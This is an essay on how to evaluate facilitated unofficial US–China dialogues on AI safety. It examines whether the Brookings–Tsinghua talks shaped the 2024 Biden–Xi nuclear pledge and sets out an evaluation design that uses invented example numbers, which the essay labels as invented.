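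One Syrian described a group of experts that met twice and gave its anonymous recommendations to the UN envoy, who passed them to the government and the opposition. The interviewee never heard what happened to them, but guessed that the government had "binned" them and that the opposition might have read some. An organiser could have reduced this uncertainty by asking the envoy's office for a reply.

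Interviewees most often explained failure by saying that there were hardly any official talks to influence. They also blamed warring parties who would not listen, poor coordination between organisers, and threats to participants. These explanations are plausible, but the interviewees had an interest in blaming something other than the quality of their ideas.

Carstarphen and Shapiro read the files of the 105 projects, which ran between 1992 and 2015, and studied 23 of them in Colombia, Pakistan, Israel and the Palestinian territories, where they interviewed 129 people. They found that no model of transfer was clearly the best. Successful projects tended to use more methods of transfer, and to combine dialogue with training and with action or advocacy. USIP also highlights the review's finding that projects aimed at changing institutions did better when top leaders knew about them and supported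 them, even if those leaders never attended.

These are correlations, and some have obvious alternative explanations. For example, a project with a large budget and a capable director can use more methods of transfer and may also succeed for other reasons. The files were often thin and relied on grantees' accounts of their own work. Many of the projects also involved young people or village leaders, whose routes to influence differ from those of nuclear experts.

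The review found no statistically significant relationship between a project's success and either the length of the project or the length of its dialogue, which may surprise advocates of sustained dialogue. Dialogues of more than 100 hours or ten days were more common among the most successful projects than among the least successful, but the difference fell just short of significance. The sample included so many different kinds of project that the review could easily have missed a real benefit.

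Since then, the evidence has not improved as much as one might hope. Nine years later, Baggerman, Cuhadar and Wall (2025), in *Monitoring Dialogue in Conflict-Affected Contexts*, were still calling for robust evidence that dialogue works.

### Influence without changed minds, and the reverse

An evaluator who finds the memo with the odd figure of 36 hours has good evidence that the workshop influenced policy, but still doesn't know whether it changed anyone's thinking. The participant who wrote the memo may have favoured advance notice for years, and the workshop may only have given her a convenient document to attach.

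People who agreed with each other from the start can also influence policy. Paffenholz and Hashem's clearest written evidence of influence comes from women's and civil society groups that wanted women included in Syria's peace process. The UN Security Council adopted some of the groups' wording in 2015. This influence came from advocacy, which did not require changing an adversary's mind.

One of their interviewees, who worked on Yemen, made the same distinction about meetings with think tanks in the Gulf states. The interviewee said the meetings were not necessarily effective at changing minds, but could influence directions, float possibilities and test how governments would react. A funder might reasonably pay for that, but it isn't evidence that the facilitator helped people to think differently.

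To credit the facilitator, the evaluator would also have to show that the facilitation changed a participant's belief and that this changed belief reached the ministry. Process tracing can help only with the second point, and none of the cases above shows both.

A lack of influence on policy is just as hard to interpret. The Communist Party rejected Chinese experts' advice on official nuclear talks. Those experts may still have learned a great deal from the Americans, but a policy record would not show it.

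When governments rarely listen, policy is weak evidence of whether a workshop changed participants' minds. Suppose that 10% of workshops that change minds go on to influence policy, and that 5% of those that change nobody's mind do so too, because someone was already promoting the idea. An evaluator who starts with a 50% chance that a workshop changed minds should lower it only to about 49% if the workshop has no influence on policy, and raise it only to about 67% if it does.

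The result also depends on when the evaluation ends. An evaluator who judged the scientists' talks on missile defence in summer 1967, just after Kosygin rejected their argument, would have recorded a failure, but the two governments signed the treaty less than five years later.

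## What unofficial AI dialogues can show so far

Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, has counted 12 unofficial AI dialogues between China and the West, according to Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026. Two of the best-known dialogues differ in subject and format.

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. It focuses on military AI, and its participants include academics, retired officers and former officials. The International Dialogues on AI Safety began in England in October 2023. Leading AI scientists and some governance experts, mostly from China and the West, meet there to discuss how to keep advanced AI under human control.

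### Four kinds of achievement

Organisers' claims about these dialogues are easier to judge if we separate activity, output, learning and policy influence. Participants can meet often and publish a great deal without changing anyone's mind or any policy. The 14 meetings that the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had held by June 2026, for example, are a measure of activity (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, 2026).

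| | Brookings–Tsinghua | International Dialogues on AI Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | 14 rounds since 2019 | Meetings in England, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai between 2023 and 2025 |
| Output | Parallel glossaries, research reports and crisis scenarios | Joint statements calling for limits on dangerous AI |
| Learning | Participants say they understand the other side's terms and fears better | The statements show agreement, but not whether anyone changed their mind |
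| Policy influence | Participants link their work to the 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons | Governments later agreed to some similar ideas, whose origin is unclear |

The scientists' joint statements are hard to interpret. Their Beijing statement of March 2024 proposed "red lines" for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, or make it much easier to design weapons of mass destruction. But two of the people behind it, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, had already published a warning about advanced AI together in October 2023. The scientists may have learned a lot from each other in Beijing, but the statement shows only what the signatories were willing to say in public. To show that the scientists had learned from the meeting, the organisers would have needed each scientist's own list of red lines from before it.

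### Who runs the meetings

Brookings and CISS run their dialogue jointly, as the hosts of the US–China nuclear dialogues do. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024) says that the teams meet in neutral countries and that the Berggruen and Minderoo foundations have paid for the work. Several participants described the meetings at a January 2025 webinar, transcribed in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), and none mentioned an outside facilitator.

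The participants did some of a facilitator's work themselves. Jacquelyn Schneider, who studies war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote crisis scenarios for the American side and made sure nobody could tell which country had suffered the imaginary accident. Sometimes the Chinese side wrote the scenarios, and when the two sides met in person, Americans and Chinese could play on the same team. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, also credited its privacy, its dinners and the memos each side wrote in advance. Any of these could have helped, but nobody varied them in a way that would show which did.

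The International Dialogues are closer to having a third party, because a non-profit called the Safe AI Forum organises them. But these meetings have produced joint statements, whereas Kelman's facilitators told participants that nobody expected an agreement. An organiser who has to get scientists to sign a joint statement before a meeting ends has a reason to steer them away from their disagreements, which Kelman's facilitators would have wanted to explore.

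These accounts come from organisers and participants, and none is an independent evaluation. The webinar opened with a speech by Andrew Forrest, the founder of the Minderoo Foundation.

Kimmel provides a small outside check. He asked seven former US officials who had negotiated with China, and six people involved in unofficial dialogues or AI safety, to rate 12 possible topics for official talks. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable. But the former officials gave only two topics a better-than-even chance of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix vulnerabilities in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about nearly every topic.

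This is only suggestive, because the sample was 13 people, all Kimmel's contacts or referrals. It could be that people who run dialogues overrate what dialogues can do, as Rouhana suspected, or that people in unofficial talks have noticed a Chinese willingness that former officials have missed. Seeing which topics the governments make progress on would help to tell these explanations apart.

### What the AI glossary shows

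The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue's most tangible product is a glossary. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's CISS said at the webinar that the nuclear powers' official glossary had encouraged the two teams to attempt one for AI. CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) reports that the Chinese experts proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42, and that the two sides had jointly interpreted 25.

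Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) explains that American and Chinese experts wrote parallel glossaries, each with its own definitions. Neither is official. The American version came out on 30 August 2024, with nine terms added in March 2025 and one more, apparently "dual-use technology", on 20 January 2026. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) reports that, for the 2025 additions, the two sides proposed 20 terms about AI risk and then each defined nine of them.

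Publishing two sets of definitions is more informative than publishing a compromise that hides the differences, but it doesn't show that the participants' thinking changed. A Chinese participant could have approved her own side's 25 definitions without reading the American ones.

The definitions do show how easily experts could misunderstand each other. The American glossary counts a risk as existential if the event would permanently harm at least 20% of the world's population, or leave at least half of the world's infrastructure or livable environment unusable for a time. The 2023 forecasting project on AI risk counted only extinction or permanent collapse. An expert might reasonably put existential risk at 15% under the first definition and 1% under the second. If she told a colleague who used the second definition that the risk was 15%, he would think her far more pessimistic than she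 is.

The American usage of "strategic stability" has also changed. In the nuclear dialogues, Americans generally applied the term only to nuclear weapons and arms races. The AI glossary defines it as a temporary condition in which neither side has a rational incentive to start using military force of any kind. Chinese experts who learned the old meaning in Beijing or Hawaii would need to learn the new one.

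### What participants say they learned

Meserole made the most useful claim at the webinar that participants had learned something. Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos on how AI systems can fail. He said the memos made it harder to argue that one's own side had to cut corners because the other side didn't understand the dangers and would rush ahead. This belief about the other side is specific, and it would affect how fast someone thought her own military should adopt AI.

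The memos are also the closest thing in any of these US–China dialogues to a record of what participants thought at the start. An outside evaluator could ask the same people for new memos and have the other side grade the old and new ones blind. The memos are an imperfect baseline because each side wrote them for the other to read and may have left out its doubts. They also don't show what each side expected the other to write, so we can't tell whether anyone was surprised.

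Schneider said the choice of scenarios was also informative, because the two sides tended to propose different ones. A team that keeps proposing accidents with conventional weapons probably has different worries from one that keeps proposing disinformation. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity scholar, said discussing the scenarios helped him understand how a future conflict involving AI might unfold. He was describing something he learned about the subject more than about Americans, and he might have learned it from a war game with Chinese colleagues.

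A disagreement at the webinar shows why these claims need testing. The moderator, Ryan Hass of Brookings, said his Chinese colleagues seemed more sceptical than Americans that artificial general intelligence (AI that equals or surpasses human thinking) would arrive soon, or at all. Dong Ting of CISS offered an explanation based on Chinese and Western philosophy, and Lu said he didn't expect current methods to produce it. Xiao then pointed out that Chinese experts disagreed fiercely about this and that some scientists strongly believed it was coming.

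Hass may have known this and been describing only the people in the dialogue. But if Americans leave 11 rounds of talks thinking that Chinese experts in general are sceptics, they have learned only what the Chinese team thinks. An evaluator could check for this mistake by asking the American participants what share of Chinese AI researchers expect artificial general intelligence by 2035, and comparing their answers with a survey of those researchers.

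Xiao believed the dialogue had met its original aims of better communication, understanding and trust among the experts, but said that political tension had limited its progress. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Hass describes the progress as jagged, with some meetings seeming to achieve nothing and others achieving a lot. If he's right, an evaluation of any single round could easily be misleading.

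### Did unofficial talks lead to the 2024 nuclear pledge?

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the most important policy result that anyone connected with the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has linked to it, and the public record is good enough to start tracing where the affirmation came from.

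| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2019 | The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue begins |
| 2022 | The United States, Britain and France commit themselves to human control over nuclear weapons decisions |
| February 2023 | Washington includes the commitment in a proposed international declaration on military AI |
| By November 2023 | Washington removes it because some countries object |
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi agree to hold official talks on AI |
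| 5 April 2024 | Brookings reports that the two teams share an understanding on human control of nuclear use |
| 6 April 2024 | CISS publishes its own list of points of agreement, which doesn't mention nuclear weapons |
| May 2024 | Officials meet in Geneva for the first US–China talks on AI |
| August 2024 | Senior officials meet in Beijing, and the two teams publish their glossary |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi make the pledge |

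The dialogue passes the easy test of timing, because its participants had agreed on the principle at least seven months before the presidents did. Colin Kahl, who led the American team, told the webinar he was proud that the presidents had endorsed it, but he didn't say the dialogue was the cause. Forrest went further and seemed to credit the glossary. That can't be the full explanation, because the glossary came out less than three months before the pledge, when official negotiations had been going on for most of a year.

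We know this from *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026). Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, writes that the statement took more than a year to negotiate. He explains that Chinese officials are inherently sceptical of American proposals for reducing risk, and that Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere, so agreeing would put some distance between Beijing and Moscow. He calls Track 2 talks valuable but doesn't say that they helped produce the pledge.

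His silence is weak evidence against the dialogue. Negotiators have reasons to emphasise negotiation, and an official who got a useful hint from a think tank might forget it or prefer not to mention it. But if his dates are right and official negotiations began by autumn 2023, an evaluator has to show that the dialogue discussed nuclear control before then. It may have, since Schneider recalled that even the teams' first attempt at scenarios included AI and nuclear use. Notes from that session would settle whether it did.

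American officials clearly didn't need Chinese experts to give them the idea, because they had committed to it in 2022. By November 2023 they wanted to discuss it with China, according to Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, quoted in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China*. The idea may even have come into the dialogue from the government, since Kahl was the Pentagon's top policy official when Washington made the commitment and joined the dialogue afterwards.

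So the dialogue could have mattered in two ways. Chinese participants might have persuaded their own officials that the American proposal was not a trap. They had ways to do so, since the CISS team included retired colonels, the director of a security institute at a Beijing think tank, and members who preferred not to be named. Or the Americans might have told the White House that Beijing was likely to agree in the end, which would have made it easier to keep negotiating for a year. I find the second, more modest claim more plausible, but there is no direct evidence for either.

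The two reports of April 2024 don't help much. The Chinese experts at CISS may have left out nuclear weapons because their government had not yet taken a position and they didn't want to take one first. Or they may have thought the point less important, or less settled, than the Americans did.

Official talks may explain the pledge instead. aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, credits it to the Geneva meeting of May 2024. Kimmel adds that the two governments set up a working group on nuclear command and control that year. If that group drafted the statement, the unofficial dialogue was not the immediate source, though it could still have helped prepare the group's members.

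#### What the evidence is worth

The method from the previous section helps show how little we learn from the order of events. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 20% chance that unofficial talks made a real contribution to the pledge. All the numbers here are invented.

If the talks mattered, there might be a 90% chance of finding that participants had agreed on the principle beforehand. But almost everyone agrees with it, so the chance might be 70% even if the talks made no difference. Finding the earlier agreement therefore raises the evaluator's estimate of the probability that the talks mattered only from 20% to 24%.

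Now suppose she finds a Chinese foreign ministry paper from before the pledge that recommends accepting it and cites the dialogue. The chance of finding such a paper might be 30% if the talks mattered and 2% if they didn't. The second figure is above zero because officials sometimes cite experts to support a decision they have already made. On its own, this paper would raise the probability that the talks mattered from the original 20% to 79%.

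#### What Geneva suggests

The official meeting in Geneva may count against the dialogue. In April 2024, Brookings expected official and unofficial talks to inform each other, and suggested topics for the officials to discuss. The officials met a few weeks later, and Hass has since called the meeting "shambolic". He says that it lacked diplomatic preparation and that the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and what they would achieve. If unofficial talks had been preparing both governments for more than four years, we might have expected the officials to agree at least on the meeting's purpose.

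Others judge the Geneva talks less harshly. Sullivan says they produced no significant results but identified areas of risk that needed more work. Sun Chenghao of CISS calls them a cautious but meaningful step. Sullivan and Hass each had reasons for their views. Sullivan was defending his administration's diplomacy, while Hass was explaining in 2026 why the next talks should be better prepared, which unofficial dialogues offer to help with.

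I would treat Geneva as moderate evidence against the broad claim that the dialogue had prepared the two governments to talk about AI. It is weaker evidence against a narrow claim about nuclear weapons, because a principle can reach a minister through a trusted adviser even when the people organizing the meeting have never heard of the dialogue. If such a badly prepared meeting had a 40% chance of happening when the unofficial talks were influencing officials on nuclear control, and a 60% chance when they weren't, the evaluator's estimate of the probability of that influence would fall from 20% to 14%.

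#### Documents that would settle it

Five sets of papers would answer most of these questions:

- The dialogue's own agendas, memos and notes from 2019 to 2023, which should show when nuclear control first came up and who raised it.
- White House and State Department papers from 2023, which should show when Washington first proposed the pledge and why it thought China might agree.
- Chinese foreign ministry and military papers on whether to accept, including any reports that CISS sent them.
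- The records of the Geneva meeting and the 2024 working group.
- Successive drafts of the statement, with each side's changes.

The Chinese records matter most, because China's position was the one in doubt, but they are the least likely to become public. Americans can start requesting Biden's presidential records in January 2030, though classified ones will take much longer. The dialogue's notes are the easiest to get. Brookings and CISS could let an outside researcher read them in confidence and publish only the date the subject first appeared.

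Even proof that the dialogue contributed would not show that it changed anyone's mind about nuclear weapons. Sullivan remarks that it would be hard to find a reasonable person who wants to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. The participants presumably opposed this before they met, but they could have learned that the other side opposed it too and would be willing to say so.

### Official talks since May 2026

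After Geneva, the governments held no official talks on AI for more than two years, although they had meant to continue. The Chinese summary of Sullivan's August 2024 meeting with China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, pointed to a second round, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams kept meeting during the gap, so the unofficial talks preserved a channel but weren't enough to restart the official one.

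In May 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to hold official talks on AI. China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, suggested the talks could begin within four to eight weeks. By July, officials were aiming for September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

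China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the talks took place in New York on 20 September, during a round of trade negotiations led by Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry calling the talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade mechanism.

Putting trade negotiators in charge changes how unofficial dialogues can influence policy. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai point out that diplomats and science and technology officials shaped the 2024 round. The Brookings–Tsinghua participants are mostly security specialists, whose contacts are likely to be in defence and foreign ministries. An evaluator who interviewed only officials from those ministries in 2026 could conclude that the dialogue had reached the right people, even if the treasury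 secretary's staff had never heard of it.

Later that month, the two presidents met in the United States and agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese announcement in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) calls it "artificial intelligence" throughout. The governments used these different names after experts had spent seven years working on a common understanding of terms.

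Bessent set out plans for the dialogue in a speech on 10 November. The plans included sharing methods for testing AI and an alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later, the presidents met again in Shenzhen. Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

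But Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports his remarks but doesn't mention the separate November round of the dialogue that the governments had promised in September.

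Supporters of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue could claim this as a second success, because its participants had agreed by April 2024 that AI-enabled weapons need appropriate human oversight or control. They could make a similar claim about the incident channel. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, suggested emergency contact points for AI three weeks before the presidents agreed to the channel, and the scientists who met in Venice in September 2024 had called for international preparations for AI emergencies.

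With so many dialogues under way, some of these matches are bound to be coincidences. If each of the 12 dialogues in Concordia AI's count had an independent 10% chance of recommending any particular idea, there would be a 72% chance that at least one had recommended whatever the governments eventually agreed to. An evaluator who starts with an official agreement and looks for a dialogue that had recommended it will usually find one. A better method is to start with everything a single dialogue recommended and count how much of it governments adopted.

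The wording of the incident channel could provide a stronger test. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the governments to use it, so officials will have to define them. The American glossary includes the phrase "out of control AI-powered military crisis". Few people would invent that phrase independently, so if it appeared in the official rules, somebody involved in writing them had probably read the glossary. The glossary's definition of "meaningful human control" would be much weaker evidence, because the American experts took it from an earlier paper that officials could have read.

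## How to evaluate the facilitation of an AI safety dialogue

Organisers of a new AI safety dialogue can avoid the main weakness of existing ones by planning the evaluation before anyone meets. *Guide for Evaluation of Facilitated Dialogues* (Krasovska and Kyselova, 2026), written for a Ukrainian programme of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), offers the most detailed recent guidance. Evaluators tested a draft on five dialogues in 2025. The guide mainly concerns dialogues among Ukrainians, for example between residents and local authorities, and it relies on participants and facilitators to say what changed. Experts from rival states need more protection than the guide provides, and evaluating the facilitator requires a comparison.

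A timetable might look like this:

| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| Four months before | Agree on what should change, what would count as failure and who will see the data |
| Three months, two months and one week before | Ask participants the same questions each time |
| During each meeting | Record what the facilitator does |
| Last day of each meeting | Repeat the questions |
| Within two weeks | Call every participant to ask about harm |
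| Six months after | Interview participants and repeat the questions |
| Eighteen months after | Interview them again and trace up to three named ideas |

### Before the first meeting

People involved in a dialogue often want the evaluation to answer different questions. Shillings and Jones (2021), in *Best Practices in the Measurement and Evaluation of Track Two Dialogues*, note that some want to know whether they got value for money, others whether the dialogue affected the conflict, and others how well a facilitation technique works. With 16 participants, an evaluation that tries to answer all these questions will probably not answer any of them well. The organiser, facilitator, funder and a member of each delegation should therefore agree on a one-page document that states the main outcome, how the evaluator will measure it, and the smallest change worth having. For example, they might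 aim for participants to predict the other delegation's answers at least five points more accurately on the facilitated topics than on the rest.

Krasovska and Kyselova set a much lower bar in their guide. They list nine kinds of change in participants, covering knowledge, attitudes and behaviour towards oneself, other people and the conflict. Evaluators who find even one may say that the dialogue achieved initial results in changing participants. If each kind of change had an independent 10% chance of being found by mistake, a dialogue that changed nothing would have a 61% chance of passing. They do tell evaluators to check reported changes in interviews, but a participant who reported a change out of politeness could confirm it for the same reason.

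Mediators reasonably object to fixing the outcome so early. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (2017), a mediation organisation based in Geneva, argues that traditional evaluation methods treat mediation as a straight line from plan to result. The most important result of a dialogue on AI incidents might be that two participants started talking about cyberattacks. To capture unplanned results like this, the evaluator can ask everyone an open question about what has changed and report the answers separately from the main result. If the group changes its aim between meetings, the organiser can write a new page and date it.

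Choosing the topics is partly a safety decision. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, warn that an AI dialogue could help a rival build more dangerous systems, or reveal AI capabilities that a government wants to keep secret. Even safety research can make systems more dangerous, because a technique that makes a model easier to control also makes it more useful, including for attacks. They suggest less risky topics, such as outside audits, norms about what researchers publish, and red lines for developers.

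If the questionnaire asked what the other country's best models could do, better predictions might mean that someone had leaked a secret, and the evaluator would record the leak as learning. It is safer to ask what experts think developers should do, or how well they expect a safeguard to work.

The topics also have to leave the delegations something to learn about each other's views. If both delegations already know that they agree about a topic, their predictions will be accurate from the start. The organiser can drop such topics after the first round of questions and use the later rounds as the baseline, so that chance doesn't exaggerate the improvement. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is a good place to look for topics. It compares 44 American and Chinese documents from governments and companies, and finds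 strong overlap on some risks, such as users knowing too little about how a system works, and weak overlap on privacy. However, the documents were collected in April 2024, and American policy has changed since.

Questions asked beforehand can put people off. The OSCE's 2022 review of evaluation methods, *Evaluating Facilitated Dialogue*, reports that interviews before a dialogue make some participants think they have joined a research project. Kelman preferred to ask questions casually while briefing the group. But casual questions don't produce numbers that an evaluator can compare, so the organiser should keep the questionnaire and explain it in the invitation. AI researchers are used to testing whether a method works, and many may find a questionnaire less odd than a dialogue that nobody plans to evaluate.

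### Recording what the facilitator does

An evaluator who finds that facilitation helped will want to know what the facilitator did so that others can repeat it, but evaluations seldom record this. Fisher and colleagues cite a review that found studies of dialogue had focused on participants and largely left out facilitators' experiences.

Krasovska and Kyselova recommend that facilitators keep a journal of the changes they notice, which nobody else may read without their permission. The journal helps them remember, but an evaluator can't check it. The facilitation team should also fill in a one-page log of each session, without names or opinions. The log would record the time spent on the topic, how many attempts each delegation needed before the other accepted its summary, what the facilitator did when the discussion stalled, and where she departed from her plan.

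The log need not take long. BMZ's *Monitoring and evaluation of Dialogue sessions*, guidance from the German development ministry, calls for a 15-minute team debriefing after each session, once the participants have left. A team member should keep the log, because the OSCE review advises against recording equipment and against bringing in outsiders to take notes. Since a team member may want to flatter the facilitator, the log should consist mostly of things that can be counted.

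The chair of an ordinary session needs to keep the same log, so that the evaluator can tell if he starts asking for summaries in the afternoon after watching the facilitator do it all morning.

### Measuring what lasts

Participants should answer the questions again before anyone leaves. Krasovska and Kyselova suggest setting aside time for this on the agenda and having the facilitators present to explain anything unclear. With experts from rival states, the evaluator should explain the questions instead, and the facilitator should leave the room so that participants feel less pressure to please the facilitator.

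The guide treats results that last at least six months as long-term, and warns that changes become hard to trace after three or four years. Essential Partners, an American organisation that runs dialogues, measures its results immediately after a project and again a year later, according to its *Monitoring, Evaluation and Learning System*. Interviews at six and eighteen months are a compromise. The first round shows whether participants retained what they learned, and the second comes late enough for governments to have had time to act, but early enough for people to remember who said what.

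To assess long-term results, Krasovska and Kyselova recommend interviewing three or four people from each group, chosen with the facilitators' help. In a dialogue of 16 people, the evaluator can interview everyone, which removes the risk that the facilitator will unintentionally leave out a participant who left angry.

Before the last meeting ends, the participants should write down up to three ideas they hope will reach their governments. For each idea, they can answer the three questions in Paffenholz and Hashem's framework for planning transfer: what they want to pass on, to whom, and how. An entry might read, "A common form for reporting AI incidents, to the office in each government that would receive the reports, in a two-page note from two participants." Naming the ideas in advance makes it harder to mistake a coincidence for the dialogue's influence.

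### An example with 16 experts

Suppose countries A and B each send eight experts to a four-day dialogue on AI safety. Sixteen is a typical size, since most problem-solving workshops have 15 to 20 participants, according to Fisher and colleagues. The organiser chooses ten topics. A computer randomly assigns four to facilitated problem-solving, four to ordinary discussion led by a chair, and two to no discussion. It also randomises the order of the eight sessions. Each session lasts three hours and uses background papers of the same length.

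The questionnaire has two questions on each topic, with answers from 0 to 100. One question is how likely an outside audit would be to detect a model's most dangerous abilities before its release. For each question, participants give their own answer and predict the other delegation's median answer. Each participant gives 40 numbers in total, which takes about 20 minutes. The error is the distance between the prediction and the other delegation's actual median.

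These are the invented results, in points:

| Topic | Format | Error before | Error after | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red lines for developers | Facilitated | 31 | 10 | 21 |
| Outside audits | Facilitated | 26 | 11 | 15 |
| What researchers should publish | Facilitated | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| Risk assessment before release | Facilitated | 19 | 15 | 4 |
| How accidents could become catastrophes | Chaired | 30 | 21 | 9 |
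| Tests for dangerous abilities | Chaired | 27 | 21 | 6 |
| Limits on use after release | Chaired | 23 | 18 | 5 |
| Safety of AI agents that interact | Chaired | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The average error falls from 25 to 12 points on the facilitated topics and from 25 to 20 on the chaired ones, so participants improve by 8 points more with the facilitator than without her.

Assigning topics at random within one group rules out many other explanations, such as an unusually open-minded group or a new policy paper that made all of B's views easier to predict. The result is evidence that the facilitated sessions taught these 16 people more about each other's views than the chaired sessions did. It doesn't show that anyone changed their mind about AI, which part of the facilitator's work helped, or whether another facilitator would do as well.

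#### How learning might spill over

The 8 points would underestimate the facilitator's effect if learning spilled over from the facilitated topics to the others. For example, if A's experts learn in the session on audits that B's experts see audits as a cover for industrial espionage, they can use this to predict B's answers about tests for dangerous abilities, a topic the group discussed without the facilitator. Habits from the facilitated sessions may carry over too. If 3 of the 5 points of improvement on the chaired topics came from the facilitated sessions, the facilitator's advantage over a meeting without her would be 11 points instead of 8.

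The format could also make the facilitator look better than she is. Participants might rest during the chaired sessions and save their best arguments for the others, in which case a meeting with only chaired sessions would have gone better than these did.

If participants learn more in the later chaired sessions than in the earlier ones, they may have picked up the facilitator's habits. The evaluator can also check the two topics that nobody discussed. If the error on those falls from 25 to 23, for example, then news, practice with the questionnaire and spillover together explain those 2 points. This suggests that spillover was small, though it could be larger between topics as closely related as audits and tests.

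#### Why the result remains uncertain

The computer assigned topics to formats, so the comparison between formats has a sample size of eight, even though sixteen people making predictions on every topic produce 128 sets of answers. Some topics are easier to learn about than others, and the facilitator may have been assigned easier ones by chance.

To check how easily chance could produce a difference of 8 points, the evaluator can go through all 70 ways of dividing the eight topics into two groups of four, keeping each topic's improvement the same. In eight of the 70, or about 11%, the two groups differ by at least 8 points in one direction or the other. A difference this large would therefore be somewhat unusual if the format had no effect. By a standard calculation, the plausible range for the facilitator's advantage is about −2 to 18 points. The difference also depends heavily on one topic,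 red lines, without which it falls to about 5 points.

A funder could reasonably hire this facilitator again on such evidence, but shouldn't announce that facilitation works. If three dialogues with similar variation between topics produced the same average difference, the plausible range would narrow to about 3 to 13 points. Organisers therefore have a good reason to use the same kind of questions. Baggerman and colleagues wrote their guide partly to encourage dialogue programmes to collect comparable data.

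### What would count as success

A good meeting can have an unnecessary facilitator, and an excellent facilitator can run a meeting that no government ever hears about. The agreed page should therefore set separate standards. These numbers are only suggestions:

| | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| The facilitator | Errors end up at least 5 points lower on facilitated topics than on chaired ones, with at least 3 points of the advantage left after six months | Chaired topics do as well or better |
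| The meeting | Errors on discussed topics fall by at least 5 points more than errors on topics left out | Errors fall no further on discussed topics than on the others |
| Policy influence | Within 18 months, a document or an official with no stake in the dialogue confirms that a government used a named idea | None of the named ideas reached anyone who could act on it |

In the example, the average error fell by 9 points across the eight topics discussed, compared with 2 points on the topics left out, so the meeting meets its standard. The facilitator meets the first half of her standard, subject to all the uncertainty described above. If errors had fallen to 12 points in both formats, the meeting would have been even more successful, but the evaluator would have found no measurable benefit from the facilitator.

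A fair standard for a dialogue's policy influence has to account for how governments work. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both the United States and China, where the officials who know most about testing AI models often have little power to act, and those with power often lack that knowledge. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models for the US Commerce Department, can make recommendations but can't stop a company from releasing a model. A dialogue could convince everyone at the center and still change no policy. The evaluator should record separately whether an idea reached an office, whether the office used it and whether the government adopted it. The last is very weak evidence of how well the facilitator did.

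#### Useful results without agreement

Some of the most useful results of a dialogue are disagreements. Suppose experts from state A arrive thinking that state B doesn't take audits seriously, and B's experts think that A wants audits to spy. After three hours, they write down that both sides favour outside audits before release, but that A would let auditors examine a model's internal workings and B would only let them question the model. They still disagree, but officials could now look for a kind of audit that needs no access to the model's internals.

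Dropping a bad idea can be just as valuable. For example, six participants might be about to spend two years on an attractive proposal for a joint testing laboratory when a retired official from each side explains that her government would never let its companies' models leave the country. An hour's discussion would then have saved them a great deal of work.

An organiser could abuse this category by calling every failure to agree a clarified disagreement. A disagreement should count only if it is written down in words both delegations accept and is more specific than anything they wrote beforehand. A dropped proposal should count only if a participant who supported it in the first questionnaire can name the objection that changed her mind.

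### What would count as failure or harm

A dialogue can also fail in ways that average scores don't show. A's experts might learn to predict B's while B's experts learn nothing. Participants might also become more confident without becoming more accurate, which is worse than no change, because an adviser who is sure of a wrong answer is more dangerous than one who admits she doesn't know. The evaluator can detect this unwarranted confidence by asking participants how far off they expect their predictions to be.

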